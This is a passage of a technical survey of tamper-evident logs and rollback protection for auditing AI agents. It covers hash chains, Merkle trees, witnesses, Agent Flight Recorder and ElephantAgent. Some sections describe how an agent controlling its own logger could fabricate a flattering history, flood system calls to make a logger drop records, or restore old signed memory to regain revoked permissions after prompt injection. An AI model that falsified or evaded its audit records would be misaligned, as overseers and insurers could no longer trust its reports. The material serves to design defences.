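| Change, insert or reorder entries | Detectable from the tags | Possible without detection |
| Delete entries from the middle | Detectable from the chain and the tags | Possible without detection |
| Delete entries from the end | Often undetectable at first | Possible without detection |

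Schneier and Kelsey write in one sentence of the 1998 paper that the intruder cannot create future entries. This must be a slip, because the intruder has *A*<sub>t+1</sub>, and they write in the introduction and the conclusion that an attacker can continue the log.

Cryptography cannot prevent someone from deleting log entries. It can only reveal the deletion once the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. Preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a printer. The astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

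The auditor may not know *t*, the time of the break-in. An intruder whose break-in left no entry can keep writing ordinary entries, and could even stage a fake attack hours later to mislead investigators about when the real one happened. So although the design protects entries written before *t*, the auditor cannot always tell whether a normal-looking entry was written before or after the break-in.

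The guarantee also depends on checking every tag. Schneier and Kelsey proposed checking only the hash chain and the final tag, reasoning that a MAC on the last link covers all the links before it. Ma and Tsudik found an attack on this shortcut. An intruder who arrives after entry 20 can edit entry 5, recompute the chain from there, leave the old tags on entries 5 to 20, and add entry 21 with a valid tag. The chain and the final tag both pass the check, so a verifier can detect the forgery only by checking the tags on entries 5 to 20.

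### Cutting off the end

Even checking every tag does not reveal truncation, in which an intruder deletes the last entries of a log. If entries 18 to 20 recorded the break-in and the intruder deletes them, the first 17 entries still have correct links and tags.

The intruder cannot continue the log from there, because the next entry would need *A*<sub>18</sub>, which the machine has erased. For the same reason, the intruder cannot add the special entry that marks a log as properly closed. The log stops at entry 17. The trusted machine will detect the problem if it has already received a later entry, or if it has evidence that the logging machine was busy afterward. Otherwise it may detect nothing, because, as Ma and Tsudik observe, most systems log events when they happen and not at a fixed rate, so a silence could mean that nothing happened.

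One way to detect deleted entries is to store the entry count separately from the log. *BioFirewall* accepts a separately kept count and hash when it verifies a log, and *Safety Does Not Compose* uses a checkpoint that includes the log's length. Both methods detect a log that is shorter than the last stored count, but they can miss the deletion of entries written after that count was stored.

Ma and Tsudik's repair needs no frequent contact with another machine. The logger keeps a single tag for the whole log, and folds each new entry into it:

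*μ*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*μ*<sub>i−1</sub>, mac<sub>A<sub>i</sub></sub>(*L*<sub>i</sub>))

Here *L*<sub>i</sub> is the new entry. The logger then erases the previous tag *μ*<sub>i−1</sub>, the entry's own MAC and the key. An intruder who arrives after entry 20 finds only *μ*<sub>20</sub>. To pass off the first 17 entries as the whole log, the intruder would need *μ*<sub>17</sub>. The intruder can't feasibly derive *μ*<sub>17</sub> from *μ*<sub>20</sub>, and computing it from the start requires keys that are no longer on the machine.

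Ma and Tsudik's basic scheme also saves space. It needs only two tags for the whole log, one for a reviewer and one for the trusted machine, while Schneier and Kelsey's design needs 512 bits per entry if the hash and the MAC are 256 bits each. The second tag is necessary because anyone with the reviewer's key can also forge the reviewer's tag. But when the check fails, the auditor learns only that something in the log is wrong, not which entry.

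Public-key signatures let reviewers verify a log without holding a key that can forge entries. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used them to separate writing a log from verifying it, but Ma and Tsudik found that this design was still open to truncation. Ma and Tsudik's own public-key version combines signatures into one, much as the MACs are combined, but it is slow. The fastest of three variants took 5.55 milliseconds per entry on a laptop of the time, and verifying 10,000 entries took about 21 seconds.

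### Nitro

Busy servers can produce log entries much faster than that. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster system called Nitro, which records the requests that programs make to the Linux kernel. Ordinary loggers put these records in a queue before saving them, and an attacker who gains administrator rights quickly enough can alter the queue. Nitro uses eBPF programs in the kernel to tag each record immediately and replace the key. The design assumes that this happens before the attacker gains control, so the records of the break-in itself are already tagged.

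Like Ma and Tsudik's scheme, Nitro keeps a running tag. It also saves copies from time to time, which help an auditor find the part of a damaged log that is still intact. Saving them unencrypted would make truncation possible again, because an intruder could cut the log back to the point of an old copy and present that copy as the current tag. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, had this weakness. Nitro hides each copy with a mask. From its secret state *S* it derives three values with a keyed function *F*:

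- the next state, *F*<sub>S</sub>(0)
- the next key, *F*<sub>S</sub>(1)
- the mask, *F*<sub>S</sub>(2)

It then overwrites *S*, so an intruder cannot recompute the mask and recover the old tag. The tags are 64 bits long, so a blind guess has about a 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of being correct.

The researchers measured overhead as the extra processor time that logging adds to a workload. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, added 15.9% to 895.1%. In stress tests, Nitro improved on existing tamper-evident logging by a factor of 10 to 25. On more realistic workloads, such as web browsing and file compression, its overhead was on average less than a quarter of QuickLog2's. The researchers chose Nitro's settings from combinations that kept average overhead in the stress tests below 32%.

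Nitro also loses far fewer records than QuickLog2. In a simulation of a heavily loaded mail server, QuickLog2 lost 93.92% of its log data and Nitro lost 0.37%. Nitro's highest loss in seven stress tests was 2.17%. These tests overload the logger, so losses in normal use should be smaller. But tags can't recover records that the logger drops, and an agent with a shell could exploit this without forging anything. It could start a program that makes an enormous number of system calls, which might cause a logger like QuickLog2 to drop an important record.

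### A break-in at entry zero

All these designs depend on the logger working correctly until the break-in, and they protect the *t* entries it wrote before then. For a server that runs normally for a year before an attack, *t* could be in the millions. If an AI agent controls its own logger from the first entry, *t* is zero, so these designs protect none of its entries.

Such an agent has *A*<sub>0</sub>, and nothing forces it to erase old secrets. It can wait until the run is over, invent a more flattering history, and compute every key, link and tag for it. The trusted machine will find every tag correct. Ma and Tsudik's single tag and Nitro's masks do not help, because both also start from a secret that the logger has. A successful check then shows only that the log came from someone with that secret.

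Schneier and Kelsey considered logs on a computer whose owner might want to "rewrite history". But they proposed combining their scheme with tamper-resistant hardware and regular inspections, so that the owner of an electronic wallet could not easily read its secrets. They also suggested that "mobile computing agents", which in the 1990s meant programs that move from one computer to another, could use such logs when running on a malicious host. With today's agents, auditors often worry instead that the agent will tamper with a log on an honest host.

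Some agents fall between these extremes because they go wrong partway through a run. Suppose a coding agent works properly for 40 steps, then reads a web page containing malicious instructions and starts to follow them. If its logger has been erasing old keys, the first 40 entries are safe even if the agent now takes over the logger, and they may include the request for the web page. *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes this kind of attack. An agent that learned in training to falsify records could do so from its first step. An auditor usually cannot tell in advance which kind of agent wrote the log.

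The design helps against both kinds if the logger and its keys are out of the agent's reach before the first entry. Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the harness write to the log and keeping the log in append-only or tamper-evident storage. This would stop a malicious add-on from overwriting the log, unless the add-on runs with the same permissions as the harness, but it would not stop the harness itself. *aiAuthZ* goes further by keeping the log on a different machine from the agent and giving the agent's harness no keys. Its log is a plain hash chain, so an agent that broke into that machine with full privileges could rewrite everything unless someone had kept an outside copy. Adding keys that change with each entry would protect the entries written before the break-in, probably including some traces of the attempt.

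If the company that runs the agent also runs the logging machine, it can read *A*<sub>0</sub>, so for an insurer who suspects the company, *t* is still zero. Someone else would have to run the logger, or the company would have to use hardware that it cannot open without being detected. *Hearsay* documents that a seal can verify even when the record is false, so even a logger that nobody has tampered with depends on what the harness sends it. A logger in the kernel, or at a gateway through which every tool call must pass, depends less on the harness's reports.

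Many AI agents also have a fast, permanent network connection, which an electronic wallet in 1998 did not. Schneier and Kelsey write that their problem does not arise if the logging machine can send every entry to the trusted machine as it is created. For an agent in a data center, sending entries immediately is simpler than changing keys and protects more. A logger that is dishonest from the start can still send false entries, but once they have arrived, it cannot change them after learning what the auditor is looking for. Changing keys is still useful for the short interval before an entry arrives, and for agents on laptops and other devices that may be offline for hours.

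## Merkle-tree logs and outside witnesses

An anchor is a copy of a log's latest hash (a short fingerprint of the log) stored outside the log, where its writer cannot change it. An anchor helps an insurer who suspects the company that keeps the log, while keys that change with each entry do not.

To confirm one old entry in an anchored hash chain, the auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the anchor, which can mean downloading most of the log. The auditor also cannot tell whether the company gave somebody else an anchor for a different log.

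### Dating a document

Anchors began as a way to date documents. Inventors have long recorded ideas in lab notebooks whose sewn-in, numbered pages make later insertions hard to hide. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for an equivalent for digital files, which people can alter without leaving a physical trace. In their basic scheme, a client sends the hash of a file to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, without seeing the file. But a dishonest service could sign a false date.

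Their first remedy links the certificates together. The certificate for request number *n* contains the time *t*<sub>n</sub>, the client's number *id*<sub>n</sub>, the submitted hash *y*<sub>n</sub> and some linking information, *L*<sub>n</sub>, from the certificate before it:

*C*<sub>n</sub> = (*n*, *t*<sub>n</sub>, *id*<sub>n</sub>, *y*<sub>n</sub>; *L*<sub>n</sub>), where *L*<sub>n</sub> = (*t*<sub>n−1</sub>, *id*<sub>n−1</sub>, *y*<sub>n−1</sub>, *H*(*L*<sub>n−1</sub>))

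The service also tells each client who made the next request. Someone who doubts certificate 50 can therefore ask client 51 for certificate 51, which contains the hash from request 50, and then continue to client 52. To back-date a document to position 50, the service would have to change certificates that other people already hold. It could cheat only by creating a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

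The second remedy needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator that selects *k* other clients, and each of them signs the hash and the time. If a fraction *ε* of all clients is dishonest, a forger has to try about *ε*<sup>−k</sup> hashes before the generator selects only dishonest clients. With one client in ten dishonest and *k* = 20, that is 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. Haber and Stornetta add that the forger would also need a plausible document with the right hash. This is easier with an agent's log, because a language model can reword an entry in many plausible ways.

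A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain time, not that its contents are true or that no other version exists. A company could timestamp two versions of an agent's log every evening, one with the failed tests and one without, and later present whichever one it preferred.

In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta made checking more efficient by combining many hashes in a tree and publishing only the top one. They suggested printing that hash in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies and a forger would have to alter them all. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its hashes appeared in the New York Times.

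### A tree of eight entries

Ralph Merkle had earlier used such trees for directories of public keys, and they now bear his name. Here is one for a log with eight entries:

```
                  root
              /          \
          abcd            efgh
         /    \          /    \
       ab      cd      ef      gh
      /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d  e    f  g    h
     |    |  |    |  |    |  |    |
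     1    2  3    4  5    6  7    8
```

The letters *a* to *h* stand for the hashes of entries 1 to 8. The hash *ab* is the hash of *a* followed by *b*, the hash *abcd* is the hash of *ab* followed by *cd*, and so on up to the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose that entry 3 reads "3 tests failed" and that the insurer holds only the root. The company can prove that the entry is in the log by sending it together with three hashes, *d*, *ab* and *efgh*. This is an inclusion proof, and the insurer checks it as follows:

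1. Hash entry 3 to get *c*.
2. Hash *c* with *d* to get *cd*.
3. Hash *ab* with *cd* to get *abcd*.
4. Hash *abcd* with *efgh* and compare the result with the root.

If the company had changed the entry to "0 tests failed", it would have to find three other hashes that led from the new entry to the old root, which is not feasible with a sound hash function. The insurer does not need to see the other seven entries.

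Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that entries were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the insurer received the root *abcd* when the log had four entries, and later received the root for eight. The company sends a single hash, *efgh*. The insurer hashes *abcd* with it and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are the same in both versions of the log. If the company had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the company could not find a replacement for *efgh* that would produce the new root.

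The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the old root reappears unchanged in the new tree. Other sizes need more hashes. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling work out an example in which going from three entries to seven takes four hashes. A proof for *n* entries never needs more than log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, plus one, so a million entries need at most 21 hashes.

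### A keeper whom nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach developed both proofs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), for logs whose keeper may be dishonest from the start. In a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event was present, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other machines computed the signatures.

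This design doesn't require trust in the keeper, but it does require trust in others. Whoever submits an event has to submit it correctly, then pass the keeper's signed fingerprint to the auditors at once. At least one auditor has to be honest. Somebody also has to ask for the proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an event can change it without being caught. For an agent, the harness usually submits the events, so it has to be trusted to report them correctly.

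The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. Its first standard, RFC 6962, dates from 2013, and RFC 9162 is an experimental revision. A browser trusts a site because a certification authority has issued a certificate that ties the site's name to its key. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for a site without the owner knowing. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate within a set period, and browsers can refuse certificates without one.

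Site owners detect bad certificates by searching the logs for certificates they never requested. Every entry therefore concerns an outsider who knows what it should contain and has a reason to check it. Few entries in an agent's log concern such an outsider. A bank could recognize a logged payment that never happened, but nobody outside the company knows how many tests failed on the company's own machines.

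### Showing different logs to different people

A keeper can still cheat by maintaining two trees. It gives the insurer a log in which entry 3 reads "0 tests failed" and gives a regulator a log in which entry 3 reads "3 tests failed". Each log has a correctly signed root, and every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds within its own log as the logs grow. Laurie and colleagues concede that this attack, called a split view, defeats the checks in RFC 9162, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

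The insurer and the regulator can expose the fraud by comparing roots. If the keeper has signed two different roots for a log of eight entries, the two signatures prove the misconduct to anyone. This comparison is called gossip, and RFC 9162 does not define how it works.

Gossip usually happens after the fact, and it requires the two readers to reach each other. An attacker who controls one reader's network can prevent that. The readers may also not know about each other, which is fairly likely with a private log of one company's agents.

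With witnesses, readers don't need to compare roots with each other. A witness is an independent party that checks and signs the roots, or fingerprints, of logs it does not run. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes the procedure. The keeper sends the witness its latest root and a consistency proof from the last root that this witness signed. The witness checks the proof and adds its signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. The specification *tlog cosignature* has readers check for a quorum of cosignatures before they rely on an inclusion proof. They can do this without contacting anyone, because the cosignatures come with the root.

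One honest witness is enough to show that the log it saw has only grown. It cannot rule out a split view, because the keeper could show someone else a different version. To rule that out, readers have to require *N* cosignatures from an agreed group of *M* witnesses. Any two sets of *N* witnesses from that group share at least 2*N* − *M* members, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting versions. So with 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, the keeper needs at least five dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. With a quorum of seven, it needs none, since it can show one version to seven witnesses and the other to the remaining eight. It also needs none if the insurer and the regulator rely on separate groups of witnesses.

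These numbers depend on the witnesses being independent. transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines held by custodians around the world. All of them come from one team at Google, TrustFabric, and transparency.dev itself calls for more independent operators. The devices run open-source software, and a public log of firmware versions makes it harder for a corrupt TrustFabric to update them secretly. Still, 15 devices from one team provide weaker protection than 15 from unrelated organizations. Other operators are joining, but Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, for example, describes its machine as a test instance likely to encounter bugs.

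Witnesses do not read the entries. They would cosign a log full of invented test results as readily as an accurate one.

### Agent logs with a public anchor

*Agent Flight Recorder* applies these methods to agents. Each time an agent uses a tool, a recorder writes one event with eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic policy checks and their verdicts
- any human approval
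- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
- who delegated the task

The recorder stores the proposed action and the executed command in separate fields, so an auditor can see whether the harness ran something other than what the model proposed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid logging it. When one organization's agent delegates work to another's, the delegation field contains the hash of the request in the first organization's log. If the first organization later removes the request, the second organization still has the hash.

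The recorder links the events in a hash chain and collects them in batches, in the tests usually of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch *t*, with root *M*<sub>t</sub>, and ties it to the batch before:

*R*<sub>t</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>t</sub>, *R*<sub>t−1</sub>)

It then writes the 32-byte string *R*<sub>t</sub>, but none of the events' content, to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. A missing batch is detectable because the next value no longer matches.

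The company keeps the content itself, encrypted with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can check each decrypted event against the ledger without reading the other 997. This works only while the company cooperates. A court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it. If the company loses or withholds the content, the ledger proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

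The researchers measured a median of 47.6 microseconds per event for the full system, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and each event takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. The full system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's summary presents the totals as the additions. One event in a hundred closes a batch and takes about 30 milliseconds, mostly to sign the deposit. These delays hardly matter for tool calls that take seconds.

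The eight fields also make the log easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured fields returned just that one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so an investigator's results may well be less tidy.

In the tampering tests, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last event. Adding the Merkle trees raised detection to 100%. These figures apply only to a forger who does not recompute the hashes, and recomputing them is as easy for an unanchored tree as for a chain. The test with forked logs is more informative because each fork was a complete and internally valid alternative history. The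 system detected all ten forks with anchoring and none without it.

Even with anchoring, a reader has to know which ledger account belongs to the recorder. The company announces this separately, for instance in a signed notice. It could probably create a split view again by running two recorders under two accounts and giving the insurer and the regulator different notices. Both accounts would be public, but to detect the split, someone would have to notice that they belong to the same company.

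The recorder protects the events that reach it, but the design explicitly does not aim to guarantee that all of them do. An auditor can detect a missing batch in the ledger, but not an event that never entered a batch. As future work, the researchers suggest running the gateway for tool calls inside secure hardware that can prove which software it is running. An auditor could then check that the company had not replaced the gateway with one that skips events, though an action that avoided the gateway altogether would still go unrecorded.

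### The same chain without an anchor

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a simpler tool, a Python library that records how an AI-assisted conclusion was reached. Each event links back to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can start from "third-quarter revenue was $4.2 million" and trace it to the source files. A hash chain covers the whole record. Recording an event takes 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding the same data to a list in memory.

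Nakrani ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and verification detected every change. As he points out, this follows from how a hash chain works, and the trials only confirm that the code is correct. None of the trials included the attack that matters most for an insurer, in which the company changes an event and recomputes the hashes from that point on. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave alone cannot detect this and leaves outside anchoring to future work. Adding it should take little effort, since the company would only need to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

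### The time between anchors

An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 events an hour and the recorder deposits an anchor every ten minutes. Just before each deposit, the number of unprotected events is

1,000 × 10/60 ≈ 167

Someone who takes over the machine at that moment can rewrite all 167 without contradicting any anchor. Someone who takes over at a random moment can rewrite about 83 on average. Publishing a hash in a newspaper once a day would leave up to 24,000 events open to rewriting.

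Shorter intervals between deposits cost more, but the price can still be low. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives estimates for 100,000 events at a rate of one per second. Depositing in batches of 100 events, which leaves a window of 100 seconds, would cost $6,885 directly on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, batches of ten events would reduce the window to ten seconds and cost $22.95. The researchers measured the computation on a test network, but the dollar figures depend on fees and exchange rates that change constantly.

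Agents work in bursts, so it matters whether a system anchors by time or by count. If it anchors every ten minutes, an agent that makes two tool calls a second can leave 1,200 events unanchored. If it anchors every 100 events, an agent that stops after 60 may leave them unanchored indefinitely. A recorder can avoid both problems by anchoring after 100 events or ten minutes, whichever comes first. The company can also delay an anchor while it decides what the log should contain, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

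A company that is dishonest from the start can still falsify its log within the ten-minute window, since a language model can rewrite 167 entries in that time. The company has to settle on a version of events before it knows what later investigators will ask, but it has enough time to hide a failed test that it already knows is embarrassing.

### Who would have to collude

The common kinds of anchor differ in whose help the company would need to cheat:

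| Anchor | Who would have to help rewrite an anchored log | Whether the company could prepare two versions in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Public ledger | Enough of the ledger's operators to reverse a settled entry | Yes, under two accounts, both of them public |
| Timestamp authority | The authority, or someone with its signing key | Yes, without any help |
| Write-once storage | Whoever has custody of it, or nobody if the company does | Yes, unless an outside custodian accepts only one |
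| Witnesses, *N* out of *M* | At least 2*N* − *M* of the witnesses | Only with the same number of dishonest witnesses, or under two log names |

Write-once storage in the company's building protects the log from the agent and most employees, but the company can replace the whole device. A timestamp authority that also links its certificates together and publishes a hash in a newspaper is much harder to corrupt than one that only signs, but it would still stamp two versions of the same log. With a ledger or witnesses, the reader has to know which single account or log name is authoritative.

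*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a public ledger for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two organizations have already chosen an auditor, they expect a transparency log or a timestamp authority to be cheaper than a public ledger. They did not test these alternatives against their system.

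An insurer and the company it insures already know each other, so they may not need this machinery. The company can sign the latest root and email it to the insurer every ten minutes. After that, the company could not rewrite the anchored entries without the insurer's help. The insurer cannot produce the company's signature, so it could not invent a root. A regulator who received a different log could expose the split view by asking the insurer for its copy of the root.

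## Rollback: replacing a state with an older valid one

The insurer's copy of the latest root is useful because the company cannot change it. An agent that loads its memory at the start of a session usually has no outside copy to compare the memory with, and neither does a checker that reads only the final state.

Suppose an agent keeps a memory file, and a trusted program signs the file after every step. At step 4, the file allows the agent to send source code to an outside review service. At step 5, the user revokes that permission, and the program signs the updated file. Someone who kept the step-4 file and its signature then copies both over the current ones. The next time the agent starts, the signature is valid, and the restored file allows the agent to send code to the service again.

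In a rollback, an attacker replaces the current file with an older valid copy. The attacker needs no key, only the old copy and write access to the disk, which a coding agent often has. The signature shows that the key holder signed this content at some point, but not whether they signed a newer version later. Adding a date or a step number to the file does not help, because a reader who sees a valid "step 4" cannot tell whether step 5 ever existed. Encryption does not help either, since the old file still decrypts correctly.

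Parno, Lorch and colleagues warned in *Memoir* (2011) that software may err if someone returns it to a "correct but stale version" of its state. *CRISP* (2024), a system that adds rollback protection to existing programs, warns that an attacker could use a rollback to bypass the revocation of access.

### A counter that only goes up

The standard remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that a device can increase but never decrease or reset. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier systems use one. The program hashes every part of its state and combines the hashes into one fingerprint, *d*. It then signs *H*(*d*, *n*), where *n* is the counter's current value, and stores the signature with the state. When it loads a state, it checks the signature, compares the stored *n* with the counter, and recomputes *d*. In the example, the restored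 memory has the number 4 and the counter is at 5, so the program rejects the memory.

The counter must be stored where the attacker can't restore an older copy of it. If it were in a file on the same disk as the memory, the attacker could restore the old counter along with the old memory, and the two would match. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in an existing defense called tool pinning, which stores the tool descriptions that a user has approved. The rollback restored the defense's records together with the old memory, so every check passed.

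*ROTE* (Matetic, 2017) lists two basic places to keep the outside information: memory that survives a loss of power, or a separate trusted server. Both have drawbacks. Early versions of Intel's SGX, a technology for running protected programs, included trusted counters, but Burke and colleagues note that Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV do not. Computers can use a separate security chip instead, but *CRISP* describes the counters on such chips as slow and short-lived.

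*ROTE* has several machines protect one another from rollbacks, because a single machine cannot prevent them efficiently. Keeping the counter in one machine also makes it hard to move the program to another. An attacker would have to reset all of the machines to break *ROTE*'s protection.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a further problem caused by crashes. Suppose the machine raises the counter to 6 and loses power before it saves the new memory. After restarting, it finds memory 5 and counter 6, just as it would after a rollback. If it instead saves the memory first and loses power before raising the counter, memory 5 still matches the counter, so the machine would accept it even though memory 6 exists.

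### How ElephantAgent checks an agent's memory

ElephantAgent is a protocol that gives AI agents this kind of protection. It covers what Jin and colleagues call the contextual state, the part of an agent's input that the agent treats as authoritative:

- the tools, including their descriptions and permissions
- long-term instructions, such as the system prompt
- the transcript of queries, tool results and replies
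- selected files, such as the agent's notes

Rollback protection doesn't cover other files in the workspace, such as build outputs and logs, because running programs constantly rewrite them. A results file that contains "tests passed" would normally get no protection.

A program called the Context Guard runs alongside the harness in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A separate service runs in the same kind of hardware on other machines and keeps the list of authorized fingerprints. For each query from the user, the protocol works as follows:

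1. The guard hashes the current contextual state and sends the service a fresh random number.
2. The service returns the latest step number and fingerprint, signed together with that random number.
3. If both match the local state, the agent works from the checked content, which the guard holds in protected memory. Otherwise the query stops.
4. After the agent has called its tools, the guard computes the next state and saves an encrypted note of the intended change.
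5. The guard sends the new fingerprint to the service, which accepts it only if its step number is exactly one higher than the last. The service returns a signed receipt.
6. Only then does the guard update the files on disk and store the receipt in a local ledger.

In the example, the service holds the number 5 and the fingerprint of the step-5 memory. The restored memory has a different fingerprint, so the query stops before it reaches the model. Replaying an old answer from the service would not work, because it contains the wrong random number.

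The guard uses the note in step 4 to recover from crashes. After a restart, it compares the note with the service's latest entry. If the service has already accepted the change, the guard completes it. Otherwise, the guard discards it.

Some changes come from the user, who might edit an instruction file by hand. The guard cannot distinguish such an edit from tampering, so it prompts the user to approve the exact content before and after the change.

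### What the proofs assume

Jin and colleagues prove that if the guard's check succeeds, the agent has received the latest state, and that this state developed from the approved starting point through authorized steps. They also prove that the sequence of states matches that of an ideal system in which nobody can tamper with the memory from outside.

The proofs rest on five assumptions. Two are standard ones about signatures and hash functions. The third, taken from an earlier system called Nimble, is that the service never drops or reorders entries. The fourth is that the guard and the service can authenticate each other. The fifth, that the guard runs correctly and nothing bypasses it, is probably the hardest to satisfy. The guard has about 12,000 lines of code and shares the protected area with the harness, so the design is far from the small, verifiable mechanism that Anderson asked for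 in 1972.

The researchers read the harness's source code to find the routes by which content reaches the model. One easily missed route opened after the guard inspected a request, because the harness waited for other work before sending it and a tool could change in the meantime. In four controlled tests, the changed tool got through every time until the researchers added a final check. An overlooked route would break the proof's assumption without causing any visible error in the proof.

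An authorized state can also contain harmful content. In another experiment, the agent retrieved text with malicious instructions through an ordinary tool call, and the guard committed the result with a valid receipt. The same happened when the researchers rewrote a workspace file that the agent later read. Every continuity check passed in all ten trials. The receipts show that the agent received this text at step 3, but not whether the text was genuine.

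### Tests and costs

The researchers added the protocol to DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding agent, and compared it with five existing defenses, with ten trials of each attack. The rollback attack restored an old memory that listed a review service as trusted, although the user had since revoked that trust. The attack succeeded if the agent leaked the targeted content to the service. The agent leaked the content under all five defenses. MemLineage signs every memory entry, but the agent still leaked the content in all ten trials because the old entries carried valid signatures. A-MemGuard uses a language model to look for suspicious memories, and it prevented the leak in three trials, when the model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe.

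ElephantAgent blocked every rollback. It also blocked every attack in which a supplier changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, while three of the five other defenses failed that test. In another 140 trials, the researchers attacked the protocol itself, for instance by impersonating the service or crashing the guard halfway through an update, and every attack failed. These trials mostly confirm that the code does what the proofs require, and they did not include an attack on the hardware.

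On five coding tasks, the protocol added 2% to 7% to the total time, after the researchers removed variation in the model's own speed. This came to between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds per trial. The guard's own work took longer as the state grew:

| Size of the contextual state | Time per step without ElephantAgent | Time per step with ElephantAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 733 KB | 22 ms | 45 ms |
| 1,895 KB | 22 ms | 75 ms |
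| 2,911 KB | 23 ms | 97 ms |

The guard rehashes the whole state at every query. Jin and colleagues suggest a hash chain over the transcript, so that the guard would only have to process the new part.

The test deployment was less independent than the design. The service ran as five copies on two rented machines in one data center, with three copies on one machine. If that machine had failed, the service would have lost its majority and the agent would have stopped. The researchers also loaded the secret keys locally. A company that did this in a real deployment could keep a copy of the service's signing key and sign any state as the latest. For real deployments, the researchers recommend a key service that releases keys only to approved code.

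### Deleted records

Encryption does not stop anyone from deleting the local ledger and the saved copies of earlier states. Jin and colleagues prove that deletion can only shrink the history. Every record that remains is genuine and keeps its original position.

If someone deletes the record of step 5, in which the user revoked the permission, the agent still cannot resume from step 4 because the service has stored the later fingerprint. An auditor can detect the deletion from a gap in the numbering or, if the deleted records came last, by checking the service's latest step number. But the auditor cannot recover the contents of step 5 from its fingerprint, and so can no longer prove that the user revoked the permission.

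Deletion also ends the current session, and the user must approve the local content before a new session can start. A careless user might approve the step-4 memory, and a company that wants the old permission back might do so deliberately. The proofs exclude both cases by assuming the user is trustworthy. That assumption suits a company worried about intruders, but an insurer would want the right to see who approved each starting state.

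### Deliberate rollbacks

Administrators have good reasons to restore old states, such as when a new software release crashes. A strict counter treats every such repair as an attack. Burke and colleagues built Rebound, a system that permits authorized rollbacks and records them as new events. If an administrator restores version 4 after version 5, the log shows both versions, the return to version 4, and who ordered the return and why.

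Rebound also protects the list of versions that the administrator chooses from, by including it in the latest signed state. Otherwise an attacker could supply an old list, with its valid old signature, and lead the administrator to pick a version that others had withdrawn as unsafe. Rebound added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5% to complex ones.

For auditors, the more important choice is to have a separate monitor write the log. Burke and colleagues argue that the application under audit cannot be the trusted source of evidence about itself. If it kept its own list of rollbacks, it could leave one out.

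ElephantAgent uses a deliberate rollback to recover from malicious text. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read the verified history of ten attacked sessions and correctly identified the step where the malicious text entered in each, and it raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. The user could then restore the last state saved before that step. Before the restore, the guard closes the old ledger with a special entry that no state can match, so nobody can later bring back the contaminated memory.

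Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not undo what the agent did in the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent restored to a point before a payment may send the payment again. The agent tends to word its second request slightly differently, so the recipient may treat it as new. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a crash can cause the same duplication under ElephantAgent, and recommend attaching a unique label to each request so the recipient can recognize a repeat. Only 27 of the 435 works covered in *Always-On Agents* offer any rollback mechanism.

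### What trusted hardware can show

The guard relies on a service running on someone else's machine, so it needs a way to learn what that machine is running. Remote attestation provides one:

1. When a protected program starts, the hardware records a measurement, which is essentially a hash of the program's code.
2. The guard sends a random number.
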